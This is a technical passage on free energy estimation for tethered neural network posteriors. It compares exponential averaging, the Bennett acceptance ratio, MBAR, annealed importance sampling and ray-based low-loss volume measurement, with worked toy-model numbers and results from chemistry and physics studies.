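Thermodynamic integration averages the loss at many temperatures and adds up the results. Averaging an exponential of the loss instead gives the free energy difference between two temperatures without an integral, so there is no quadrature error. This works only if the distributions at the two temperatures overlap, meaning they put probability on the same weights. Overlap is hard to get with thousands or millions of weights.

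### One-sided averages

Take two inverse temperatures β₀ < β₁ and let u(w) = (β₁ − β₀)·nL_n(w). Multiplying the integrand of Z(β₀) by e^(−u) turns it into the integrand of Z(β₁), so

Z(β₁)/Z(β₀) = E₀[e^(−u)],

where E₀ is the average over the tempered posterior at β₀. Taking minus the logarithm gives

ΔF = F(β₁) − F(β₀) = −log E₀[e^(−u)].

Robert Zwanzig published this formula in 1954. Chemists call it free energy perturbation, and statisticians call it importance sampling. The same argument in the other direction needs only samples from β₁:

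ΔF = log E₁[e^u].

Both formulas are exact. With β₀ = 0, the first seems to give a network's free energy without simulation, because we can draw weights directly from the Gaussian tether.

Rare samples dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose we draw 100 samples from the tether of the thousand-dimensional bowl (κ = 0.01, n = 10⁶, γ = 1). Their total losses average 5 million, and the lowest is typically about 4.46 million. That one sample contributes almost all of the average of exponentials, so the estimate of F is about 4.46 million, while the true value is 4,605. If we instead draw 100 samples from the posterior, their losses average 500 and the highest is about 558, so the reverse formula underestimates F at about 553.

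Because the logarithm is concave, the forward estimate is too high on average and the reverse estimate is too low. *FEAT* (He, Du et al., 2025) uses such a pair as upper and lower bounds on a free energy difference. For the bowl, these bounds are correct but too loose to be useful.

To see how many samples we would need, compare the mean square of the weights e^(−u) with the square of their mean. The ratio is roughly the number of samples that it takes to get one effective sample. In the bowl, each direction contributes a factor of

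(1 + nκ/γ) / √(1 + 2nκ/γ) = 70.7,

and a thousand directions give 70.7^1000, or about 10^1850. For the reverse formula the ratio is infinite.

A Gaussian fitted to the basin would be a much better starting point than the tether, but small errors in the fit also multiply across weights. If the posterior's precision (one over its variance) is 10% higher than the fitted Gaussian's in every direction, the ratio is 63 for a thousand weights and about 10^1802 for a million. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* warns that Gaussian proposals usually fail in high dimensions.

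### Combining samples from both sides

A better estimator uses samples from both temperatures. Let q₀ and q₁ be the unnormalised densities, so that q₀ = φ(w) exp(−β₀nL_n(w)) and likewise for q₁. For any function α(w) that leaves the integral finite and nonzero,

Z₀·E₀[αq₁] = ∫ α q₀ q₁ dw = Z₁·E₁[αq₀].

Dividing gives the bridge identity:

Z₁/Z₀ = E₀[αq₁] / E₁[αq₀].

Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, start from this identity, which statisticians use under the name of bridge sampling. Setting α = 1/q₀ recovers Zwanzig's formula, and α = 1/q₁ recovers the reverse one. The lowest variance comes from

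α ∝ 1 / (N₀q₀/Z₀ + N₁q₁/Z₁),

where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of samples. This function gives most influence to weights that both distributions visit.

The optimal α contains Z₀ and Z₁, whose ratio is what we are trying to find, so we have to solve for it iteratively. With equal numbers of samples, the identity becomes

ΔF = C − log( E₀[f(u − C)] / E₁[f(C − u)] ), where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^x).

Any constant C gives the right answer with unlimited samples, but the noise is smallest when C = ΔF. So we guess C, compute ΔF, use the result as the new C, and repeat until C stops changing. At that point the two averages are equal. This method is the Bennett acceptance ratio (BAR), which Charles Bennett published in 1976. With unequal numbers of samples, the best C is instead ΔF + log(N₁/N₀).

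BAR can also be read as logistic regression with only the intercept left to fit. Suppose someone mixes the two sets of samples and removes the labels that record which β each sample came from. When C = ΔF, f(u − C) is the probability that a sample with a given loss came from β₁. BAR chooses the ΔF that makes the true labels most likely. *Equilibrium Free Energies from Nonequilibrium Measurements Using Maximum-Likelihood Methods* (Shirts, Bair and colleagues, 2003) derives BAR this way and shows that no estimator that is unbiased in large samples has a lower variance.

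That result takes the samples as given. *A characteristic of Bennett's acceptance ratio method* (2009) points out that researchers rarely use the best split of effort between the two sides, and that it is not always clear in advance whether two-sided sampling will beat one-sided sampling. For a network, draws from the tether need no Markov chain, so it makes sense to take more of them, although each still requires a loss evaluation.

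The precision of BAR depends on a single measure of overlap. With N independent samples from each side, Baron and Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Accelerating Chemical Potential Calculations with Minimal Normalizing Flows*, give the variance as

(2/N)(1/H − 1), where H = ∫ 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁) dw.

H is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no weights in common. For the bowl, a single jump from tether to posterior gives an H below 10^(−849). BAR would need about 10^850 samples, which is far fewer than 10^1850 but still impossible to draw.

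BAR still returns a number when there is no overlap. Every sample then lies far out in a tail of f, where f is an exponential, so the solution reduces to the average of the two one-sided estimates. For the bowl, this average is about 2.23 million.

### How close the temperatures must be

The usual remedy is to insert intermediate temperatures, apply the estimator to each neighbouring pair, and add up the free energy differences. The spacing depends on σ, the standard deviation of u across samples. If u is roughly Gaussian, a one-sided estimate needs about e^(σ²) samples per step, so σ should stay below about 1.

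In the bowl, the precision in each direction is γ + nβκ. If δ is the difference in log precision between neighbouring temperatures, then σ² ≈ dδ²/2, so δ has to be about 1/√d. Log precision changes by log 10,001 = 9.21 over the whole path from tether to posterior, so the path takes about 290 temperatures for a thousand weights and about 92,000 for 10⁸.

BAR can use wider steps, because H shrinks roughly as e^(−σ²/8). Steps can be nearly three times as wide without much loss of precision, so a hundred temperatures would be enough for the bowl, though the number needed still grows as √d.

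Thermodynamic integration has no such requirement. It needs the mean loss to vary smoothly between temperatures, and neighbouring distributions can be completely disjoint. The table shows typical estimates of F with 100 independent samples at each temperature and temperatures evenly spaced in log precision:

| Temperatures | Forward | Reverse | BAR | Integration over log(β + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
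| 2 | 4,460,000 | 553 | 2,230,000 | 4,605 |
| 11 | 6,790 | 3,310 | 5,050 | 4,605 |
| 292 | 4,606 | 4,604 | 4,605 | 4,605 |

The last column makes integration look better than it is, because choosing c requires a good guess at the curvature. But the number of temperatures integration needs does not grow with d.

Once the temperatures are close enough together, BAR and integration are about equally precise. With 292 temperatures and 100 samples at each, both have a standard error of about 1.2. Integration could get the same precision by spreading the same 29,200 samples over only eleven temperatures. That would require less equilibration, since a chain has to equilibrate at every new temperature before its samples can be used.

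For a real network, the required step size depends on the learning coefficient λ rather than the number of weights. The variance of u is the squared step in log β times β² Var_β(nL_n), and the second factor is about λ in a simple basin. The one-sided formula therefore needs steps of about 0.7/√λ in log β. With λ = 100,000, covering four orders of magnitude in β takes about 4,000 temperatures, even if the network has 10⁸ weights.

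Some sampling methods already use closely spaced temperatures. *Measuring free energy in parallel tempering Monte Carlo* (Wang, 2015) computes the free energy of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet, from runs in which copies at different temperatures swap states. Wang prefers exponential averaging to integration because integration needs data at many temperatures to be accurate. Copies rarely swap unless their distributions overlap, so a run with frequent swaps already meets the main condition for exponential averaging. The same would apply to the swapping runs that Baldock and Marzari used for small networks.

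### Pooling all the temperatures

BAR looks at one pair of temperatures at a time. Shirts and Chodera extended it to use every sample from every temperature at once, and called the result the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). For tempered posteriors, the equations are

F_i = −log Σ_w [ exp(−β_i nL_n(w)) / Σ_k N_k exp(F_k − β_k nL_n(w)) ].

The outer sum runs over the samples from all temperatures. We start from a guess for the F_k, compute new values from the right-hand side, and repeat. The equations determine only differences between the F_k, so we set F(0) = 0 at the tether. With two temperatures, MBAR is the same as BAR.

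The prior cancels from these equations, so MBAR needs only one number per sample, the total loss. It can also estimate F at temperatures that nobody sampled if their N_k is set to zero. *Optimal estimates of free energies from multi-state nonequilibrium work data* reports that, in a molecular simulation, adding data from intermediate states reduced the standard deviation by a factor of 5.1 compared with BAR between the two end states. One nanosecond of simulation was then as informative as 26 nanoseconds at the end states alone. MBAR still needs an unbroken chain of overlapping temperatures.

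Reweighting can also show, with little compute, how much F depends on the tether. To go from γ to γ′, we average exp(−(γ′ − γ)‖w − w*‖²/2) over samples from the posterior and correct for the Gaussian's normalisation. For the original bowl, doubling γ changes the exponent by about 0.05 per sample, so a few samples give the new F almost exactly. For the bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1, the exponent varies by about 10 between samples, so we have to change γ in smaller steps.

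### Tests in chemistry and physics

Shirts and Pande (2005), in *Comparison of efficiency and bias of free energies computed by exponential averaging*, compared exponential averaging, BAR and thermodynamic integration. On solvable toy problems, each method was the most efficient in at least one case. They then simulated inserting and deleting a simple particle and a much larger molecule in water, and BAR had significantly lower bias and variance than the other two in every test, especially when overlap was small. Shirts and Chodera, citing this work, say that BAR can be more than ten times as precise as exponential averaging.

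Ytreberg, Swendsen and Zuckerman, in *Comparison of free energy methods for molecular systems*, found almost no difference between BAR and integration. In one test they changed the charge of a particle in a box of 500 water molecules, simulated 21 stages including both end states, and applied all four estimators to the same samples. These are averages over 16 repeats, in kilocalories per mole (one is about 1.7 units of F):

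| Simulation steps | Integration | BAR | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.4 | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| 17,000 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 | 16.8 |
| 130,000 | 18.34 | 18.28 | 18.76 | 17.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.28 | 18.21 | 18.20 | 18.25 |

The two studies probably disagree because of the shape of the integrand. Ytreberg and colleagues' integrand was so smooth that more elaborate integration rules did not change the result. *Implementation of adaptive integration method for free energy calculations in molecular systems* says that BAR and MBAR typically need fewer stages than integration to reach the same precision, unless the integrand is very smooth.

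The bounds assume equilibrium samples, but the simulations in the first row of the table had not had time to equilibrate. After 2,000 steps, the forward and reverse estimates are 28.7 and 20.0, while the value from long runs is about 18.2, below both. BAR and integration were both too high by about 6 for the same reason, because no choice of estimator corrects for samples from the wrong distribution.

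*Round-Trip Updates of Learned Nonequilibrium Hamiltonian Paths* (Qian, 2026) tests how the errors grow with system size in a lattice field theory, where each site of a grid carries a real number. A trained model generates paths from a simple distribution towards the target, and the log ratio of forward and reverse path probabilities replaces u. On square lattices of up to 256 sites, BAR agreed with thermodynamic integration to within about 0.02 in log Z.

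Qian then trained a model on 512 sites and applied it unchanged to larger lattices. At 512 sites and the weaker of two couplings, the forward, reverse and BAR estimates were all within 0.02 of the integration result. At 4,096 sites, the forward estimate of F was 2.2 too high and the reverse estimate was 1.5 too low, while BAR was within about 0.02.

The Gaussian formulas explain why BAR stays so much more accurate. The variance of the log ratio grew in proportion to the number of sites and reached about 26. At that variance, a reliable one-sided estimate would need about e^26 paths, or more than 10¹¹, but Qian had 65,536. BAR needs a little over a hundred independent paths from each side for a standard error of 1.

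BAR also has its limits. *Rapid Neural Network Prediction of Linear Block Copolymer Free Energies* (Chen and Alexander-Katz, 2026) simulates polymer chains made of two kinds of beads and gradually increases the repulsion between them from 0 to 40. Its staged calculation applies BAR in steps of 2 and adds up the results. Applying BAR in a single step from zero gives the same answer when the repulsion is weak, but the two results diverge as the repulsion grows and the two kinds of beads separate. The staged values are the study's only reference, so the comparison doesn't prove them right. They are probably more reliable, though, because neighbouring stages overlap and the end points hardly do.

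### Exponentiating a noisy loss

All of these tests used exact energies. For large networks, researchers usually estimate the loss from a minibatch. In thermodynamic integration, that adds scatter but no bias. Exponentials behave differently. If u carries independent Gaussian noise ξ with mean zero and variance s², then

E₀[e^(−(u + ξ))] = e^(s²/2) · E₀[e^(−u)].

The noise raises log Z by s²/2, so the forward estimate of F is too low by that amount. The reverse estimate is too high by the same amount. Having too few samples shifts each estimate in the opposite direction, so the two estimates no longer bound F.

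The shift can be enormous, because u multiplies the loss by n. If the loss of a single example has variance v and a batch contains B examples, then

s² = (β₁ − β₀)² n² v/B.

With n = 10⁶, B = 1,000 and v = 0.2, roughly the value that Cai's MNIST results imply, a single jump from tether to posterior produces a shift s²/2 of 100 million. Using the 292 temperatures from before makes each step smaller, but the shifts still add up to 1.6 million, far more than the free energy itself, which is 4,605.

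The formula assumes unlimited samples. With 100 samples per temperature, the most extreme noise rarely appears, and the total shift is about 35,000. The estimate of F would be about −30,000, even though F cannot be negative when the loss is never below zero. Larger batches hardly help, because reducing the total shift to 1 would require each batch to include all but about 630 of the million examples. Subtracting an estimate of s²/2 works when s is small, but s is about 440 in the last step of this path.

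The shift cancels between two checkpoints if the noise is the same at both, but in Cai's runs the noise almost halved between epochs 40 and 100. A 5% change in v would change the 1.6 million by about 79,000. By comparison, the free energies of two checkpoints with the same loss differ by about 50·log n, or 691, if their λ differs by 50.

BAR partly escapes this problem, because the forward and reverse shifts cancel if the noise is equally large at both temperatures. But when s is large, the noise smears out f until its average is almost a straight line in u. The condition that the two averages match then becomes

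E₀[u] − C = C − E₁[u],

which puts C halfway between the two means of u. That is the trapezoid rule. With very noisy losses, BAR therefore turns into thermodynamic integration, complete with the quadrature error it was meant to avoid. In this example, minibatch noise alone would give either method a standard error of about 180.

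## Annealed importance sampling

Thermodynamic integration and bridge sampling need samples that represent the distribution at every temperature they use. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) needs exact samples only at β = 0, where they can be drawn directly from the Gaussian tether. It then moves each sample towards β = 1 without waiting for it to equilibrate, and weights the result to correct for the lag. *Annealed Importance Sampling* (Neal, 1998) proposed the method mainly for distributions with several isolated peaks, but AIS also estimates Z.

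### One run, step by step

Choose inverse temperatures 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = 1. A run then goes as follows:

1. Draw network weights w₀ from the tether, and set a running total W to zero.
2. Raise the inverse temperature from β_(k−1) to β_k while holding the network weights fixed. Add (β_k − β_(k−1))·nL_n(w_(k−1)) to W.
3. Move the network weights from w_(k−1) to w_k with a Markov chain step that leaves the tempered posterior at β_k unchanged.
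4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β = 1. The importance weight of the run is e^(−W).

The average importance weight over many runs estimates Z, and minus its logarithm estimates F.

To see why this works, let f_k(w) = φ(w) exp(−β_k nL_n(w)), and imagine infinitely many runs, each counted in proportion to its importance weight so far. After k steps, the weighted density of runs at w is exactly f_k(w). This is true at the start, because the runs come from φ and all have an importance weight of one. Suppose it is true after k − 1 steps. Raising β multiplies the importance weight of a run at w by f_k(w)/f_(k−1)(w), which turns f_(k−1) into f_k. The Markov chain step preserves any density proportional to the tempered posterior at β_k, so it leaves f_k as it is. At the end the weighted density is f_K, which integrates to Z. Therefore

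E[e^(−W)] = Z.

The proof doesn't require the chain to reach equilibrium. Even if the moves do nothing, the average is still right in principle. AIS then reduces to simple importance sampling from the tether, as Neal points out. That method gave an F of about 4.46 million for the thousand-dimensional bowl instead of 4,605.

The same identity appeared in physics a year earlier. Jarzynski, in *A nonequilibrium equality for free energy differences*, considered a system in contact with a heat bath while someone changes an external parameter over a finite time. The work W varies from one repetition to the next, but

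E[e^(−W)] = e^(−ΔF), where W = ∫ ∂U_t/∂t dt along the path.

For a tethered network, U_t is the tether energy plus β(t)·nL_n, so its rate of change is nL_n times the rate at which β rises. If β rises in jumps, the integral becomes the sum in step 2, so AIS is Jarzynski's equality in discrete time. *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (Guo, Tao and Chen, 2025) also treats it this way. A single jump from 0 to 1 gives Zwanzig's formula, and an infinitely slow change gives thermodynamic integration, in which W is the same in every run.

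### Why the network looks too complex

Even when the estimate of Z is unbiased, the estimate of F is too high on average, which makes the network look more complex than it is. As in free energy perturbation, this happens because the logarithm is concave, so the estimate of log Z is too low on average (Jensen's inequality).

On average, W from a single run exceeds F by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forward process to a reverse process that starts in the posterior. *Free energy Estimation on Any State Space* (He, Ou and colleagues, 2026) identifies this excess as dissipated work, which can't be negative on average because of the second law of thermodynamics.

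The error can go the other way in an individual run, but rarely by much. Importance weights are positive and average Z, so by Markov's inequality

P(F > W + b) < e^(−b).

With b = 5, the probability is below 0.7%. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) calls estimates with this property stochastic lower bounds on log Z. W + 5 is therefore an upper confidence limit on the complexity F, and it stays valid however badly the chain mixes. Exponential averaging between fixed temperatures has no such guarantee when its samples have not equilibrated. However, AIS needs exact losses and a chain step that exactly preserves the tempered posterior, which SGLD with a fixed step size preserves only approximately.

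### The cost on the bowl

We can work out the size of the excess for the bowl with d directions if the moves are perfect, meaning that each one produces a fresh sample at the new temperature. Zhang, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise*, give the average excess in that case as

E[W] − F = Σ KL(p_(k−1) ‖ p_k),

summed over the K steps. This is the error of thermodynamic integration when the sum uses the loss at the hotter end of every interval.

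Let R = log(1 + nκ/γ) be the total change in log precision from tether to posterior, and divide it into K equal steps of size δ = R/K. The divergence between two Gaussians centred on the same point, with log precisions that differ by δ, is ½(e^δ − 1 − δ) per direction. For small δ this is about δ²/4. Adding up d directions and K steps gives

E[W] − F ≈ dR²/(4K).

For d = 1,000 and R = 9.21, a 1,000-step run overestimates F by about 21 nats (units of natural logarithm) out of 4,605.

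Since F = dR/2, the relative error is R/(2K), or 0.46% here, for any number of directions d. The absolute error grows in proportion to d. With a million directions of the same curvature and the same thousand steps, F would be 4.6 million and the excess about 21,000.

An error of half a percent is small enough for estimating roughly how many bits a basin takes to specify, or for ranking networks whose free energies differ by several percent, but it is too large for computing posterior probabilities, which depend on e^(−F). Suppose a second basin has 2,000 directions and a curvature of about 0.0001, chosen so that F is also 4,605. Its R is half as large, so the excess is about 11 nats instead of 21. The two basins are equally probable, but comparing their average single-run estimates would make the second look about 40,000 times more probable.

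Averaging over more runs removes this error very slowly. With perfect moves, W has a variance of about dR²/(2K), which is 42 here and twice the excess. The average of e^(−W) depends on rare runs with low W, and seeing enough of them would take about e^42 runs. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) explains that the bias vanishes as the number of runs grows, but with a hundred runs the bowl estimate is still about 9 nats too high. A single run of 100,000 steps uses the same total number of moves, and its estimate is only about 0.2 nats too high, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

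Neal recommends using enough steps to bring the variance of W down to about 1, which takes 42,000 steps for the bowl. The number of steps grows linearly with d, while simple importance sampling needs exponentially many samples. AIS takes a similar amount of computation to exponential averaging with 292 temperatures and 100 samples at each. If those 29,200 samples are spread over 29,200 temperatures, one at each, AIS has the same standard error as exponential averaging, about 1.2.

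Perfect moves are unrealistic, however. Suppose instead that each move keeps a fraction ρ of every weight's displacement from w* and replaces the rest with fresh noise. The samples then lag behind the narrowing distribution, their losses are too high, and for slow schedules the excess becomes

(dR²/4K) · (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.99, the extra factor is about 100, and reducing the excess to 21 nats takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000.

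With a fixed budget of moves, adding temperatures is usually better than making more moves at each one. Neal tested this on a six-dimensional Gaussian with 200 distributions and 1,000 runs. Halving the moves per temperature raised the variance of the normalised importance weights from 1.12 to 2.18, while halving the number of temperatures raised it to 2.72.

A better starting distribution also helps, because the excess depends on the square of R. Starting the bowl from springs of stiffness 1,000 instead of the tether reduces R from 9.21 to 2.30, which lowers the excess with a thousand perfect moves from 21 nats to 1.3.

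### Running the path backwards

A reverse run starts from an exact posterior sample at β = 1 and lowers β to 0. The same proof shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so by Jensen's inequality the estimate of F is too low on average. With a thousand perfect moves on the bowl, the estimates of F average 4,626 for forward runs and 4,584 for reverse runs. The true value is between them, very close to the midpoint.

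Grosse and colleagues call this two-sided check bidirectional Monte Carlo. If the two estimates agree to within 1 nat, the true value is very unlikely to be more than a few nats away. They used the check to obtain reference values for a clustering model, a low-rank factorisation and a model with binary attributes, then tested other estimators against those values.

An exact posterior sample is hard to get. Grosse and colleagues draw parameters from the prior, then generate a dataset from the model with those parameters. The parameters are then an exact sample from the posterior for that dataset. For real data, they knew of no way to get an accurate upper bound on the marginal likelihood. Such a bound requires ruling out further probability elsewhere, whereas a forward run only has to find regions that fit the data well.

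Trained weights w* are not a posterior sample. Training lowers the loss, so w* sits near the bottom of its basin, while posterior samples are spread around the bottom. In the bowl, w* has a total loss of zero and posterior samples have an average total loss of 500. The training dynamics also determine which basin w* ends up in, and the chance of reaching a basin need not match its posterior probability.

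In a single bowl, starting the reverse run at w* does little harm. The first loss in the sum is zero instead of about 500, which lowers the estimate by another 5 nats with a thousand perfect moves. The estimate is still below F, but further from it.

With more than one basin, the check can fail completely. In the earlier pair of bowls, A is wider and B has a lower loss. The free energy of the whole region is 4,605 nats, almost all of it due to B. If training ended at the bottom of A, reverse runs start there. Forward runs also enter A, because it has the lower free energy at high temperatures. If the barrier is high, runs in both directions stay in A. With enough steps, both directions give 5,454 nats, which is 849 nats too high for the whole tethered region. It is the correct free energy for A alone, so the agreement can still support a local measurement.

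Simulated data partly solve this problem. We could draw weights from the tether, use that network to generate labels for the training inputs, and run AIS in both directions on the new labels. This would test the moves and the temperature schedule against a known exact sample. But weights drawn from a wide tether may behave nothing like a trained network, so their posterior could be easier or harder to sample. Grosse and colleagues likewise say that accuracy on simulated data gives a rough indication, but no guarantee, of accuracy on real data.

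### How many steps are enough?

The calculation for the bowl assumes a Gaussian posterior. Guo and colleagues derive bounds for a much wider class of distributions, including ones with several peaks. Their bounds are for estimating Z with a relative error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 3/4. Up to constants, this is the same as an absolute error of ε in F, which is far stricter than a relative error of ε in F. For the bowl, an absolute error of 0.1 nats is 0.002% of F.

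Their simplest result is for continuous Langevin motion with exact gradients, the process that SGLD approximates. It is enough to run for a time of

T = 32A/ε².

The action A measures how far probability has to move along the path. It is the integral of the squared speed in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the bowl, the standard deviation in each direction shrinks from 1 to 0.01, so A is at least 1,000 × 0.99², or 980. An error of 0.1 nats then requires a T of at most 3.1 million, where one unit is roughly the time that weights take to decorrelate from their starting position under the tether alone.

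This is a guarantee rather than a prediction. When the process is slow, the average excess in F is about A/T, so a T of only about 1,000 gives one nat of excess on the bowl.

Real runs take finite steps, which adds an error of its own. For AIS, Guo and colleagues bound the number of gradient evaluations by a sum whose largest term is typically

dS²A²/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the largest curvature of the energy. Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 16.

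The action can also be very large. Guo and colleagues consider two equally likely Gaussian peaks a distance m apart on a line. Their path starts with a narrow distribution around one peak and gradually loosens it. Near the end, half the probability must move to the other peak over a very short stretch of the path. The action is therefore at least of order m⁴e^(m²/40), and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with m².

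### Runs that miss a peak

This failure is hard to notice. Guo and colleagues applied AIS to a mixture of four Gaussians in only two dimensions. The estimated Z was 0.2042 ± 0.0008 times the true value, and thermodynamic integration gave 0.2427 ± 0.0016 times the true value. Both estimates were too low by a factor of more than four, but repeated runs agreed closely because they all missed the same peaks. Methods that follow a different path, obtained by reversing the gradual addition of noise, gave average estimates between 0.92 and 1.00 times the true value.

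Neal gave a similar example in six dimensions, with one peak holding two thirds of the probability. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended at that peak. Those runs received large importance weights, and the estimate of Z was 0.000766 ± 0.000127, against a true value of 0.000744. Using two or four times as many temperatures hardly helped, because it did not increase the number of runs that reached the peak.

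A hundred runs would have missed the larger peak about 7% of the time. To show the effect, Neal took the first hundred runs that ended in the other peak and got 0.000228 ± 0.000020, which is about 26 standard errors too low. An unbiased estimator can still be this far off, because it is correct only on average over all possible sets of runs, including those that reach the larger peak.

*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* warns that sudden phase transitions along the path are a problem for AIS too. Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026) tested AIS near such transitions in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm*, and it worked well on standard models of magnets. For a two-dimensional Ising model, in which each site of a grid points up or down, AIS estimated a critical temperature of 2.267 ± 0.001, compared with the exact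 value of 2.269.

Restricted Boltzmann machines were harder. They have a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, and each unit is either on or off. One machine, trained on MNIST digits, had 784 visible units and 20 hidden ones, few enough to compute Z exactly. Prat Pou and colleagues used 1,024 runs and 1,024 annealing steps. Runs that started with every unit equally likely to be on or off missed a transition near the temperature used in training and stayed in the wrong phase as the temperature fell.

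A different starting distribution fixed much of this. It gives each unit its own probability of being on. Prat Pou and colleagues estimate these probabilities by setting one layer at random and choosing the lowest-energy state for each unit in the other. Runs from this distribution found both of the machine's transitions. The distribution still has a known Z and allows exact sampling, so the AIS identity holds. Prat Pou and colleagues also studied a machine with 500 hidden units, but they had no exact value to check the result against.

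For a tethered network, the closest equivalent would be a Gaussian starting distribution with a different width in each direction. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, because it sampled the states of units and kept the network's weights fixed.

### Noisy gradients

AIS would need much less computation if each move were computed from a minibatch. But preserving the tempered posterior exactly usually requires an accept-or-reject test, which needs the loss on all the data. Zhang and colleagues removed this test. In their version, the network's weights move like particles with momentum, and the formula for the importance weight includes the change in kinetic energy at each move. This change provides the information about volume, because as the distribution narrows, the particles start each move with too much potential energy and convert some of it into kinetic energy.

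Zhang and colleagues call the method differentiable AIS because removing the accept-reject test lets them differentiate the estimate and optimise the sampler by gradient descent. The estimate of Z remains unbiased if the gradients are exact. For Bayesian linear regression, they proved that the error in log Z shrinks as 1/√K with suitable step sizes, where K is the number of steps, compared with 1/K for perfect moves. Quartering the error therefore takes 16 times as many steps, rather than four times as many.

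With noisy gradients, the error never goes away. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every choice of step sizes, with fresh momentum at each move. If η_k is the step size and Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise, the noise adds

½ Σ_k η_k² · Tr(Σ)

to the average estimate of F. Making this small requires the sum of η_k² to be small. But the weights reach the posterior only if the same sum grows without limit, so no step size meets both requirements. In simulations with 10 parameters, 10,000 examples and batches of 100, the gap failed to vanish under every step-size rule they tried.

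SGLD avoids this problem because only the distribution at the end of the run matters, and smaller steps can make the noise's effect on that distribution negligible. In AIS, every step contributes to W, so the errors accumulate. The accumulated error makes F too high, while noise in an exponentiated loss makes the forward estimate too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that all methods of this kind are fragile to gradient noise.

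Even with exact gradients, the importance weights can be very uneven. *Resampling Gradients Vanish in Differentiable Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (Zenn and Bamler, 2023) reports a low effective sample size in differentiable AIS, meaning that a few runs dominated the average. Zenn and Bamler added a resampling step, which copies runs with large weights and drops those with small ones.

Zhang and colleagues also used AIS to evaluate variational autoencoders, networks that generate an image from a short list of hidden numbers. Their model had 50 hidden numbers per image and a decoder with two layers of 200 units. They kept the network's weights fixed and integrated over the 50 hidden numbers, using 10,000 intermediate distributions and 10 runs. Integrating over the weights would involve far more dimensions, and every exact gradient would require a pass through the whole training set. For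 the thousand-dimensional bowl with moves that keep 99% of each displacement, reducing the excess to 21 nats would take 100,000 such passes.

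## Measuring low-loss volume directly

All the methods so far sample weights at one or more temperatures. We can instead choose a tolerance and measure how much of weight space lies within it. For example, we can move away from the trained weights in random directions and record how far we get before the network's behaviour changes by more than the tolerance. This needs no gradients or equilibration, so it is fast enough for language models. Wang–Landau sampling, which is much slower, estimates how much of weight space has each level of error.

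### Rays from the trained weights

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, define a basin as the weights near w* with a training loss below 0.1. To measure its volume, they pick a random direction u and find the distance r(u) at which the loss reaches the cutoff. In d dimensions, a narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to r^d, so averaging over directions gives

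V = V_ball · E[r(u)^d],

where V_ball is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

This method counts only the points that a straight line from w* can reach without crossing the cutoff. For example, rescaling a ReLU neuron moves the weights along a curve, which a straight line soon leaves. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that the method therefore underestimates the full volume, which is often infinite.

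Scherlis and Belrose weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn. This makes the volume finite and equal to the probability that a randomly initialised network lands in the region. They also replace the loss with the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained and perturbed networks. This divergence is zero at w* and never negative, so any checkpoint can serve as the centre, and the method doesn't need a reference loss, which could be wrong.

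In the thousand-dimensional bowl (κ = 0.01, n = 10⁶, γ = 1), every ray has the same length, √(2ε/κ) for a loss cutoff of ε, so a single ray gives the exact volume. If we set ε to 0.0005, the average loss of posterior samples at β = 1, the low-loss region is a ball of radius 0.32 that contains a fraction e^(−4,109) of the tether's Gaussian. The information term in the bowl's free energy was 4,105 nats. So at a suitable cutoff, the negative log volume is nearly the same as the information term.

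### Why the estimate is almost always too low

Real networks have both steep and flat directions, and most rays are then far too short. Take the earlier thousand-dimensional bowl with curvatures from 10⁻⁸ to 1, and ignore the Gaussian weighting for the moment. Along axis i the low-loss region extends a distance R_i = √(2ε/κ_i). Its volume is V_ball times the product of all the R_i, so it depends on their geometric mean. The length of a ray follows a different rule:

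1/r(u)² = Σ u_i²/R_i².

In a random direction, each u_i² averages 1/d, so the sum is close to the average of 1/R_i², and r² is close to the harmonic mean of the R_i². The steepest directions dominate that mean. In this bowl, a typical ray is as long as if every curvature were 0.054, while the volume is the same as if every curvature were 0.0001. The ray is therefore too short by a factor of about 23. Volume scales as the thousandth power of length, so the volume estimated from a typical ray is too small by 1,367 orders of magnitude, or 3,148 nats.

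The average over all directions is still correct because a few rays run almost entirely along flat axes and are long enough to make up the difference, but in practice random sampling will never draw one. A hundred rays recover about 160 of the missing 3,148 nats, and a million recover about 300. In both cases, the longest ray accounts for almost all of the estimate.

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula in which the standard deviation of the log volume grows in proportion to d. The formula has one factor of d too many in the variance, and for a smooth spread of curvatures the standard deviation grows only as √d. But if a few very steep directions dominate the average curvature, as often happens in networks, the standard deviation does grow in proportion to d.

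The Markov bound for annealed importance sampling also applies to estimates from rays, so they are very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much. Rays instead underestimate it, which makes a network look more complex than it is.

The error doesn't cancel when we compare two networks, because it depends on how widely each network's curvatures vary. A bowl with a curvature of 0.001 in every direction has 500 orders of magnitude less volume than the bowl with spread-out curvatures, but estimates from typical rays make it look 867 orders of magnitude larger than that bowl.

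### Stretching the rays with the optimiser's statistics

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flat directions more often. They draw u as before, multiply it by a matrix P that stretches the flat directions, and measure the distance r along the resulting vector v = Pu. The estimate becomes

V ≈ V_ball · average of (r/|v|)^d.

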